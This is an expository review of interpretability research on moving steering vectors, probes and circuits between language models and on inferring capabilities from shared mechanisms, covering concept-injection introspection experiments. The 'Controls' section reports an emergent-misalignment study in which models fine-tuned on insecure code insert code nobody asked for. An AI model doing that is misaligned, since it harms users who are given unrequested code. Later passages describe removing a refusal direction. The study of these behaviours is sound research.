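Researchers can use a steering vector to test directly whether an intervention has the same effect in two models, which comparing the models' circuits doesn't show. They take a vector that changes one model's behaviour, add it to the other model's activations and check whether the behaviour changes in the same way. They have to translate the vector first, because the two models' activations don't share axes and may differ in width (2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B).

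### The procedure

1. Choose a layer in each model, usually at about the same relative depth.
2. Run the same texts through both models and record their activations at each token, h_s in the source and h_t in the target. This is simplest if the models share a tokenizer.
3. Find the matrix A and the offset p that bring Ah_s + p as close as possible to h_t on average. This is an affine map, and without p it would be a linear one.
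4. Make a steering vector v in the source, for example by taking the average activation on prompts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average on prompts that don't.
5. Multiply v by A, and add αAv to the target's activations at the chosen layer.
6. Choose the strength α and measure how the target's behaviour changes.

Step 5 leaves out p because a steering vector is a difference between two activations. If the source's activation moves from h to h + v, its translation moves by

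[A(h + v) + p] − [Ah + p] = Av

Suppose activations were single numbers and the map were 3h + 50. Raising h from 10 to 12 would raise the mapped value from 80 to 86, so a steering vector of 2 becomes 6. Putting the vector 2 through the whole map would give 56, and −2 would give 44, so opposite vectors would push the target model in the same direction.

The map A describes how the target's activations vary with the source's over ordinary text, so Av is a guess at how the target's activation would change if a different text moved the source's activation by v. When the target is wider than the source, the map's outputs can't span the target's whole activation space. For example, a map from Gemma 2 2B covers at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions.

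### Maps fitted on vocabulary and on text

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (March 2025), Lee, Weber and colleagues mapped steering vectors from one model to another without running any text to fit the map. A model stores an "unembedding" vector for each token in its vocabulary and scores the token by comparing that vector with the final residual stream, so adding the vector to the stream makes the token more likely. Because later layers only add to the stream, a vector added at an earlier layer can also persist to the end. Lee and colleagues took the unembedding vectors for 100,000 tokens in two models and fitted a linear map between the two sets. Once mapped, a steering vector that favours certain words in the source model should favour similar words in the target.

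They moved vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy and preferring immediate rewards from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 into the 8B version. They also moved vectors between sizes of GPT-2 to reduce toxic text. In most cases, the translated vector had a similar effect to one made in the target model, and the tokens nearest to it tended to make sense. When they reversed the vector for preferring immediate rewards and moved it from the 8B model to the 3B, its nearest tokens included "Wait" and "waiting". The reasoning behind this method is less convincing for a vector that works by changing what later layers compute, since such a vector need not resemble any word.

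The angles between unembedding vectors were similar across different sizes of GPT-2 and of Llama 3. They matched less well across sizes of Gemma 2, and Lee and colleagues did not test steering there. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, did use Gemma 2, and fitted their map on activations from 10 million tokens of text. They hypothesize that an affine map connects the activations of any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They reason that each model holds a compressed copy of one shared set of features. If the same features are active to the same degree in both models, a matrix can undo one model's compression and apply the other's.

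They made steering vectors in the 2B model for 13 multiple-choice tasks, such as whether the model agrees with statements typical of a narcissist, and translated them for the 9B model. The score was the logit difference between the two answers. For each task, they compared the 9B model's scores under the translated vector with its scores under a vector made in the 9B model itself. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

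These correlations overstate the evidence. Both sets of scores come from the same model answering the same questions, so they would correlate perfectly even if neither vector did anything. Testing a random vector of the same length would show how much of the correlation comes from the questions alone. Bello and colleagues also translated each vector v as Av + p, which adds the same unnecessary offset p to every direction. A simpler demonstration is more persuasive. A translated vector for mentioning dogs made the 9B model turn an unrelated passage into one about dogs. Bello and colleagues also note that Oozeer and colleagues, working at the same time, got mixed or negative results from affine maps and mainly used a non-linear one.

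### Learning which layers correspond

Each of these maps joins one source layer to one target layer, and someone has to choose the pair. Bello and colleagues recommend similar relative depths, but their own map joins layer 20 of 26 in the smaller model to layer 20 of 42 in the larger. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to make the choice. For each input, the network produces weights for how much each source layer contributes to each target layer, then translates the weighted mixtures into the target's space.

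They trained a separate map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Corresponding layers came in roughly the same order in both models, but each target layer drew on a band of source layers. Limiting each target layer to one source layer made the translations worse. When they translated a smaller model's activations into a larger model's space, the nearest real activation belonged to the right prompt 81% of the time, compared with 69% for a version that paired layers by relative depth. The improvement was largest when the two models came from different families.

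Sudakov and colleagues also moved a probe, a simple classifier, which they trained on one model's activations to detect hallucinated answers to trivia questions. They then applied it to another model's translated activations. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Direction in which the activations moved | Learned layer map | Best alternative |
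|---|---|---|
| Between models of similar size | 0.683 | 0.647 |
| From a larger model to a smaller one | 0.658 | 0.654 |
| From a smaller model to a larger one | 0.693 | 0.664 |

Some of the information the probe uses therefore survives translation, even between model families, but the scores are low and the gain in the middle row is within the noise. A probe also doesn't change the model, so its success is evidence only of association, not of a shared cause.

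This flexibility makes steering harder because the map is not linear and its layer weights depend on the input. The effect of adding v therefore depends on the activation it is added to, so there is no single translated vector. The researcher has to translate the activation with and without v for every input and use the difference.

### From 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

The largest jump in model size is in Vitenko's *VERS* (2026). Reasoning models often check their work repeatedly, and Vitenko looked for a direction that would reduce this. Vitenko trained a natural language autoencoder on Qwen3-1.7B. This is a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko applied it at 35 points in one solution where the model was about to start doubting itself, and at each point replaced the description's prediction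 of what would come next with a sentence about continuing the solution. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited descriptions and those rebuilt from the originals.

In the 1.7B model, adding this vector at paragraph breaks shortened answers to GSM8K grade-school math problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. To move the vector to another model, Vitenko fitted affine maps on about 46,700 positions in web pages and reasoning text, used layers about 70% of the way through each model, and dropped the offset. The table shows the results on 400 questions from the MATH dataset and 128 harder competition problems.

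| Qwen3 model | Strength α | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH | Tokens saved, competition | Accuracy change, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The vector clearly had an effect in a model more than a hundred times larger than the one it came from. Vitenko tried several strengths on separate practice questions, discarded those that reduced accuracy too much, and kept the one whose saving was closest to the 1.7B model's. This procedure pushed the savings towards one another, which makes the nearly equal savings on MATH less remarkable.

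Vitenko also tested whether the 1.7B model's tool worked on the larger models' activations. The test translates a larger model's activation into the small model's space, describes it in words, rebuilds it from the words and translates it back. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 when the errors are as large as the activations' spread around their average. The tool scored 0.632 on the 1.7B model's own activations, 0.334 on the 8B model's and 0.386 on the 30B model's. Translating there and back without the text step scored 0.584 for the 8B model and 0.686 for the 30B model.

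In another comparison, Vitenko gave the tool the small model's activation on the same text and translated only the rebuilt result. The scores were 0.318 and 0.374, almost as high as when the tool started from the larger model's activation. The descriptions therefore seem to be mostly about the text, which both models had read, and little about the larger model. Differences between the two models' descriptions correlated only weakly (0.07 to 0.19) with differences in how likely the models were to start doubting. Steering depends on only one direction surviving the translation, but a description depends on many, so successful steering doesn't justify using other tools from the small model on the large one.

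### What a successful transfer shows

All the steering experiments above used the target model to prepare the transfer. Lee and colleagues needed its unembedding vectors, and the other researchers needed its activations. They could not have used these methods to make the same prediction about a closed model.

Transport in Pearl and Bareinboim's sense allows observing the target but not experimenting on it, so a researcher can read the target's activations to fit a map but can't try out different steering strengths there. If the researcher used a rule to fix the strength in advance, the target's response would test a transported claim. Vitenko's results don't suggest an obvious rule. The 8B and 30B models both ended up with a strength of 0.75, and the 235B model with 1.5. At a strength of 2, the 235B model hit the token limit in 39% of attempts.

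Choosing the best strength can also exaggerate an effect, because the best of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal that moved vectors between all 20 ordered pairs of five models, taking the best strength for each pair. The paper reports a win rate of 71.0% for the translated vectors, compared with 68.0% for vectors made in the target model and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage was not statistically significant, and some of it may come from the selection.

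Even a large and repeatable effect doesn't show that the vector is the variable that the target itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a simple argument for this. For small changes, the logits after steering are approximately

o₀ + αJv

where o₀ is the logits without steering and J is a matrix that records how strongly each logit responds to each number in the activation. If some vector v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ steer equally well. Behaviour alone can't tell a researcher which of them the model uses. J differs from prompt to prompt, so for v₀ to be undetectable it must have no effect on any of them, and in practice the equivalence is probably approximate.

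Venkatesh and Kurapath then used two methods to make steering vectors for five traits, such as formality, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. The two vectors for a trait often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, but the average trait scores of the resulting texts differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The scores would also be close if neither vector had much effect, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the argument.

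A fitted map might therefore find any of many directions that make the target model more formal, including one that works through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, like the direction Makelov, Lange and Nanda found in GPT-2 small. A useful further experiment is to remove the translated direction while the target model shows the behaviour without steering. If the behaviour continues, the model has another way of producing it.

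### Controls

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, shows how much steering results depend on controls. Training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts, for example by inserting code that nobody asked for. Syed trained four small models from different families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral) on the same insecure code. Each model inserted code in 4 of 115 answers before this training and in between 43 and 76 afterwards, depending on the model. For each model, Syed computed the average difference between activations before and after the training, then subtracted it from the trained model's activations as it answered. This removed the code from between 21 and 51 answers, depending on the model.

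Syed then moved the vectors between models. In 6 of the 12 ordered pairs, the translated vector removed code from between 13 and 46 answers, and Qwen's vector did nearly as well in Llama as Llama's own. However, random vectors of the same length had at least half the effect of the translated vector in all six pairs, which weakens the evidence for a shared mechanism. When Syed tested each model's own vector, random vectors had much less effect than it did in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, while the result for Gemma varied with the random seed.

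The random vectors had almost no effect in Llama when they were as long as Llama's own vector, but they removed code from at least 23 answers when they were as long as the vector translated from Qwen. The most likely explanation is that the translated vector was longer, and a long enough vector in any direction disrupts the model. Disruption is especially hard to rule out when the goal is to stop a behavior.

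Vitenko's transfers did better on this control. Random vectors sent through the same maps made the 8B and 30B models' answers about 7% longer, so neither the maps nor the size of the added vector explains why the transferred vectors shortened answers. But Vitenko's models all belong to one family, while Syed's pairs all crossed families. Neither study shows a translated vector passing a random control in a different family. The studies also differ in model size, behaviour and how they set the strength, so it isn't clear that family explains the different results.

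A random vector is an easy baseline to beat, because it rarely points in a direction that the model's activations ordinarily take. Harder baselines are a steering vector computed after shuffling the prompts' labels, or a vector made for something else. Syed substituted a vector from the wrong source model, and in five of the six pairs it did at least half as well as the right one.

A vector made in the target by the same recipe shows how much the translation loses. Vitenko built a second, more conventional vector by subtracting average activations. Made in the 8B model, it saved 26.7% of tokens, and when moved from the 1.7B model it saved 22.0%, so about four-fifths of the effect survived. (The vector made by editing descriptions saved 31.9%, but comparing that with the 26.7% would mix up the effect of the translation with the effect of the recipe.)

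Side effects need to be measured on tasks that can reveal them. The larger Qwen3 models answered at least 97.8% of the MATH questions correctly without steering, which left little room to see a change in reasoning quality. Steering made every model less accurate on competition problems. At full steering strength, the 1.7B model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at these problems. The measure of doubt counted only English words such as "Wait", so it would miss any checking the model did in Chinese.

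### When a transfer fails

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to move an entire activation instead of a steering vector. They gave Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M the same question, which required combining several facts. They then translated the smaller model's activations and put them into the larger model to test whether it could use the smaller model's intermediate computation.

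The translated activations closely matched the real ones in direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. But when they replaced the larger model's own activations, the share of outputs containing the right answer fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. The translated vectors were about 80 times too short, because the map had learned only directions. Correcting their length raised the share to 0.8%. Adding a small amount of the translated activation to the original, instead of replacing it, made no clear difference.

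The controls rule out a fault in the procedure, since putting the larger model's own activations back in left its answers unchanged. Even with a cosine of 0.97, a translated activation of the same length as the real one points 14 degrees away from it, so the error is about a quarter as long as the activation. An error of that size may matter little when a researcher adds a small translated vector to a real activation, but it may matter a great deal when the translated activation replaces the real one.

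The result still provides little evidence on whether the two models share a mechanism. The larger model answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly on its own, and written notes from the smaller model didn't help, so the smaller model may have had nothing useful to transfer. Zhang and Xin restrict their conclusion to this pair of models, this task, one layer and one kind of map.

When a steering vector from another model fails, the failure is more informative if a vector made in the target model works, because this shows that steering can change the target's behavior. In Syed's study, Gemma's own vector removed code from 21 answers, while the vectors from the other three models removed none. However, the maps used to translate those vectors into Gemma were unreliable. The translated vector from Qwen distinguished Gemma's activations before and after training only 23% of the time, which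 is worse than guessing. The transfer could therefore have failed because of the maps and not because of Gemma.

In another of Syed's pairs, the failure is harder to attribute to the map. Llama's translated vector distinguished Ministral's activations before and after training with 80% accuracy, but subtracting it left the number of answers with code unchanged. Subtracting Ministral's own vector removed code from 38 answers. The translated vector evidently overlapped with something the training had changed in Ministral, but not enough with whatever controlled the code. To find out whether any map could do better, a researcher would have to try other layers, strengths and kinds of map, and check that the same map can translate another vector successfully.

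## From a shared mechanism to a claim about a capability

When a steering vector from one model works in another, the result concerns one intervention and one kind of output. People usually want a broader conclusion about a capability, for example that the second model can learn a new task from a few examples or report on its own internal state. A shared mechanism supports such a conclusion only with further assumptions.

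### Four premises

Suppose researchers understand a mechanism in a source model and want to conclude that a target model has some capability. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Production: the mechanism produces the behaviour in the source.
2. Presence: the target has the mechanism too.
3. Role: the mechanism plays the same part in the target.
4. Evidence: the behaviour is good evidence of the capability.

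A researcher studying indirect object identification (IOI) might find heads in a larger model that resemble the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, and conclude that the larger model can keep track of the people in a story.

The argument fails if any premise is false, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Suppose a researcher gives the premises probabilities of 90%, 80%, 60% and 80%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all four hold is

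0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.35

This isn't the probability that the target has the capability, because the target might have it for some other reason. The difference matters when arguing that the target lacks the capability.

### What counts as a capability

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes a definition of capability that fits how people evaluate language models. Its running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One right answer could be luck, so he has to be right reliably. A failure doesn't prove that he lacks the skill, because the room might be badly lit. If the forgeries in a test happen to be the vases in the worst condition, Kevin could get every answer right by sorting them by condition, without being able to detect forgeries.

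Harding and Sharadin's definition covers all of these cases. A model can do X if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt format and a way of sampling answers, under which its output reliably succeeds across questions about X whenever that output is best explained as directed at doing X. Informally, the model would succeed if it "tried", though they don't assume that models have intentions.

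They suggest a behavioural test for whether an output is directed at X. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters for X, and stay the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer. If the user changes 23 to 24, the model will presumably still output 57, so addition doesn't explain its correct answer to 23 + 34.

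Such tests can't always show why a model answers correctly. For example, Harding and Sharadin note that it is unclear how much one must reword a question to rule out a memorised answer. They suggest that researchers may then have to look inside the model. A known mechanism can therefore help explain a target's correct answers, but only behavioural tests can show how often it answers correctly and over what range of questions.

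### Objections to the premises

A claim that one kind of component produces a capability can be wrong because ablating that kind often removes part of another. If the same attention heads tend to do two different jobs, researchers may attribute the capability to the wrong one. They can reduce this problem by ablating only the heads of one kind that don't also belong to the other.

Researchers can easily show that a mechanism is present in the target model if they identify it by a loose criterion, such as an attention pattern. But a head with the right pattern may have no effect on the output, so they would still have to test the mechanism's role. A stricter criterion would require an intervention in the target model, and an intervention that shows what the heads do there also tests their role. Researchers therefore have to intervene in the target model either to establish that the mechanism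 is present or to establish its role.

Two models can share a component but use it differently. For instance, copy-suppression heads hurt performance on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small but help it in Pythia. It is reasonable to guess that a fine-tuned copy of the source model will use a component in a similar way, because the two models have similar designs and training. That guess is weaker for a model from another developer.

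The evidence premise fails when a model gets right answers by a shortcut. Harding and Sharadin describe a study by McCoy and colleagues of how Google's BERT judges whether one statement follows from another. Three simple rules largely explained BERT's high scores, including one that accepts any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples where these rules gave the wrong answer. Finding the same word-matching mechanism in a second model would be a reason to doubt that model's high score. The remedy is to test models on questions where the shortcut and the capability lead to different answers.

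### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning means doing a new task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model that has picked up the pattern continues with "slow".

Induction heads looked like a natural mechanism for this, because they copy whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. The initial evidence, recounted in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), came from models with one to three layers and no MLP blocks. Induction heads appeared in these models when in-context learning improved during training, and removing the heads made it worse. For larger models with MLP blocks, the evidence was mostly correlational.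 Olsson and colleagues therefore had good evidence that induction heads help produce in-context learning in small models and that they exist in large ones, but much less evidence about their role in large ones.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found another candidate, using a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
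2. Run it on prompts with the answers shuffled among the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. In these runs, replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Do this for every head.
4. Choose the heads with the largest average effect across tasks (10 in GPT-J, 100 in Llama 2 70B) and add up their average outputs for the task in question. The sum is that task's function vector.

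Adding this vector about a third of the way through the model makes it perform the task without any examples. On questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, accuracy across six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. The vector had much less effect in late layers, so it seems to trigger later computation and not just favour certain words. Todd and colleagues made a separate vector for each model, so their results show that several models have this kind of mechanism but don't show that one vector works in all of them.

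Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (seven sizes of Pythia, four of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B). To find induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly each head, at each token in the second copy, attended to the token that had followed it in the first. For function-vector heads, they used the measurement in step 3. They took the top 2% of heads by each score.

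The induction heads and function-vector heads had no members in common in seven of the models and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the others. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly for function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a version of each ablation that spared the top 2% of heads of the other kind. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads, with ten examples per prompt. They also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, as Olsson and colleagues had.

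| Measure | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with ten examples | At 70 million parameters, both kinds of head have similar effects | Ablating function-vector heads does serious damage; above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads does about as much as ablating random heads |
| Improvement from the 50th token to the 500th | Below 160 million parameters, neither kind matters more than random heads | Above 345 million parameters, induction heads matter more, though the difference shrinks with size |

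All 12 models have induction heads, and induction scores are similar across sizes. The heads' role is not the same across models, at least for learning from examples, because their contribution falls to that of random heads as models grow. A researcher who only looked for induction heads would have found them in Llama 2 7B and could easily have overestimated how much its accuracy depends on them. Measuring the scores more carefully would not have helped, because neither kind of score showed the trend with size that the ablations did.

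Olsson and colleagues used "in-context learning" to mean a model's improvement over a long text, while most researchers use it to mean learning from examples. The same induction heads can be important for one and not the other, and Yin and Steinhardt consider this difference in definition the main reason for the disagreement over how important the heads are.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on tasks with examples and chose induction heads for their attention to random tokens, so one would expect function-vector heads to matter more on new tasks with examples. That could explain part of the difference in accuracy, but it doesn't obviously explain why the difference grows with model size. Induction may also matter more during training than afterwards. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 training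 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000, and many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Ablating induction heads in a trained model can't show whether the model would have learned the task without them.

### Concept injection in Claude

In this case, the first results came from a closed frontier model, and others then repeated the experiment on open ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that tested whether Claude models can report on their own activations, which Anthropic first released in 2025.

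For each of 50 random words, Lindsey made a vector by taking the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" that word and subtracting the average for other words. In the main prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added one of the vectors to the residual stream on some trials and nothing on control trials. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim a detection before mentioning the word, and name the right concept.

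Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. This figure probably slightly overstates its success rate, because it comes from the best of several settings. Lindsey stresses that failure is still the norm. Anthropic's production models made no false claims in 100 control trials, and injecting the vectors did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

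Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used Gemma 3 27B, among others. In the table, the figures for Qwen and Llama come from the best layer for each column and leave out incoherent answers.

| Model | Claims a detection after injection | Also names the concept | Claims a detection without injection |
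|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | None in 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | None in 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | None in 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before fine-tuning | About 40% | | 42.3% |

The basic result therefore holds outside Claude. The exact rates aren't comparable, because the studies used different strengths, concepts and rules for counting answers. The control samples are also small, so no false claims in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, and none in 100 with about 3%.

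### What the models detect

Calling this introspection depends on the evidence premise, and the replications give reasons to describe the capability more narrowly. When Qwen claimed a detection but named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. They also found that injection makes models more likely to make some absurd claims. At one setting where detection worked well, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

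*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that in smaller models, a general shift in the output scores toward "yes" can fully account for apparent success on yes-or-no questions. Llama 3.1 8B could still identify which of ten sentences the researchers had disturbed, which it couldn't do just by saying yes more often, but this worked only for injections in early layers.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added trials that use the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without intervening on its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when told how to distinguish the two. The models therefore seem to respond to unusual states in general.

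Singh and colleagues add that even perfect accuracy wouldn't prove introspection in the strong sense. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold could detect injections reliably without representing its own state as a state. Lindsey defines the target as a functional ability and says the experiments do not directly show that the model represents its own state internally. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that nobody seems to have combined all the necessary controls in one measurement, and proposes a measurement that combines them.

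The mechanism is better understood in Gemma than in Claude. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, some features in the layers after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions. They suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise favour the answer "No". Gemma lacks this circuit before fine-tuning. Naming the injected concept relies on largely separate parts in later layers.

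The replications support the claim that Claude and several open models behave similarly in this experiment. They provide no direct evidence that the circuit found in Gemma is present in Claude or plays the same role there, which only Anthropic can test. The main MLP blocks for detection in Gemma are about 70% of the way through the model, and the best layer for injection in Claude was at about two-thirds. This closeness is only weak evidence that they share a circuit, because the first figure is where Gemma detects the disturbance and the second is where Lindsey introduced it.

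### When the known mechanism is missing

The four premises don't imply that a target model without the mechanism lacks the capability. They describe one way for a model to have the capability, and the conclusion would follow only if there were no other way.

A model that lacks a mechanism found in another model may still have the capability that the mechanism supports. It might always rely on components that only act as backups in the other model, such as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. It might also use a different algorithm, as different networks do for modular addition. Mamba can do induction even though it has no attention heads and therefore no induction heads. Even in transformers with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads hardly reduces accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt, so their absence wouldn't show that a model of that size would fail at those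 tasks.

It is even harder to show that a model lacks a capability because of how capability is defined. Under Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds in *some* set of background conditions. Reliable success with one prompt can establish this, but showing that the model lacks the capability requires ruling out every prompt and every other way of drawing it out.

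A direction in Gemma's activations controls whether it refuses requests. In the introspection experiments, removing that direction raised the rate at which Gemma detected injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. The same study suggests that fine-tuning had taught the model to deny having thoughts, which suppressed correct detections. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar effect when they read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from intermediate layers. On trials where the models answered no, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and later layers then lowered it.

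The best conditions for one model also may not suit another. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model varied from under 1% to about 40% depending on the prompt, and a document explaining how introspection might work in language models improved it. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A researcher who used Qwen's best prompt on Llama would have seriously underestimated Llama.

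Negative evidence can still be useful despite these examples. Before fine-tuning, Gemma claimed a detection about as often without an injection as with one, and it also lacked the circuit. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, the ability first appeared when they trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Before that stage, the model claimed detections 11.5 percentage points *less* often on injection trials than on control trials. Afterwards, it claimed them 9.8 points more often. When the mechanism and the behaviour are both missing and appear after the same kind of training, we can reasonably conclude that the earlier model lacked the ability under the conditions tested. Drawing that conclusion only from a failed search for the mechanism would be much riskier.

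### Predicting performance from circuits

If a model's circuits are informative about its capabilities, they should help predict where it will succeed. Sun (2025) tested this in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* by checking whether a model uses the same circuit for all versions of a task. Sun scored every connection in Gemma 2 2B for its importance in addition, separately for each of 64 combinations of number lengths, from one digit plus one digit to eight plus eight. A high rank correlation between two sets of scores means that the model relies on much the same connections for both kinds of sum.

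The scores differed considerably depending on whether the longer number came first, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Accuracy also fell from 63% when a six-digit number came before a three-digit one to 41% when the order was reversed. In another model, phi-1.5, Sun found that adding parentheses to expressions such as "not True" changed the circuit and greatly reduced accuracy, even though the correct answer stayed the same.

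A changing circuit isn't always a bad sign. In expressions with "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a good model may need to process them differently. We therefore have to know which versions of the task should be equivalent before we can use the circuit to predict anything. All of Sun's comparisons are within single models. They show that inconsistent circuits go with inconsistent performance, but don't test whether a circuit in one model predicts another model's performance.

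de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, included a comparison across models. They gave 13 models from six families the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each model and format, they found the 1% of MLP units that contributed most to the answer, and measured how far the units for words overlapped with those for digits.

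Models with more overlap between English and digits were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, and the last was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the 95% interval for the English correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.92. That interval is too narrow, because several of the models belong to the same families and aren't independent.

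The researchers also made predictions about individual problems within each model. When a problem in words hardly engaged the units for digits, the model almost always got it wrong. When a problem did engage them, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. Patching those units confirmed that they affected the answers, and the effect tended to be larger on problems the model solved. The circuit's engagement is therefore a better predictor of failure than of success. This gives some support to inferring that a model will fail when a problem hardly engages the circuit, but only within a model whose circuit has already been found, and for a task the model can do in another format.

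In Llama 3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues found that a simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about the next token, did as well as the circuit or better. Measuring uncertainty requires no information about the model's internal parts. In English, the circuit accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness and uncertainty for 11.9%. In Spanish, the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%. The circuit added some information beyond uncertainty in all three languages, so the two are worth combining.

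This study compares models but doesn't apply a circuit found in one to another. Each prediction relies on the model's own circuit for digits, so the researchers had to examine all 13 models. The relationship between overlap and accuracy might carry over to a fourteenth model, but using it would still require measuring that model's overlap.

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, did carry circuits across. They scored the importance of each attention head and MLP block in a small model, then trained a matrix to turn those scores into scores for a larger one. If s is the list of scores for the 528 components of Llama 3 1B, the predicted scores for the 700 components of the 3B model are

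ŝ = sW

They trained W on five tasks and used it to predict the circuit for a sixth. To evaluate a prediction, they kept only the components with the highest predicted scores and measured how much of the model's performance remained, averaging over circuits of different sizes. The predicted circuits scored 0.44 on average across the six tasks, compared with 0.25 for a random matrix and 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model. On IOI the differences were small, with 0.31 for the prediction, 0.25 for the random matrix and 0.28 for the direct search.

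Some of this success comes from the matrix W rather than the small model's circuit. When Shao and colleagues scrambled the small model's scores before applying W, the result on one set of science questions was still 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the real scores. On several other tasks, scrambling removed nearly all of the gain, so the circuit also provides useful information. The predictions were worse for models further apart in size and for the Qwen 2.5 family.

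The method predicts which components matter in the larger model, assuming that model can do the task, but not whether it can or how accurately. To train W, Shao and colleagues had to intervene on the larger model's activations thousands of times. With a closed model, nobody outside the company that developed it could do this.

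## Whether a claim can be justified without examining the target model

Shao and colleagues ran thousands of interventions on a larger model before they could predict its circuits from those of a smaller model. Anyone with that much access could have searched for the circuits in the larger model directly. Medical researchers have the same problem when they use animals to learn about people, and philosophers of science have proposed several ways to avoid it.

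### The extrapolator's circle

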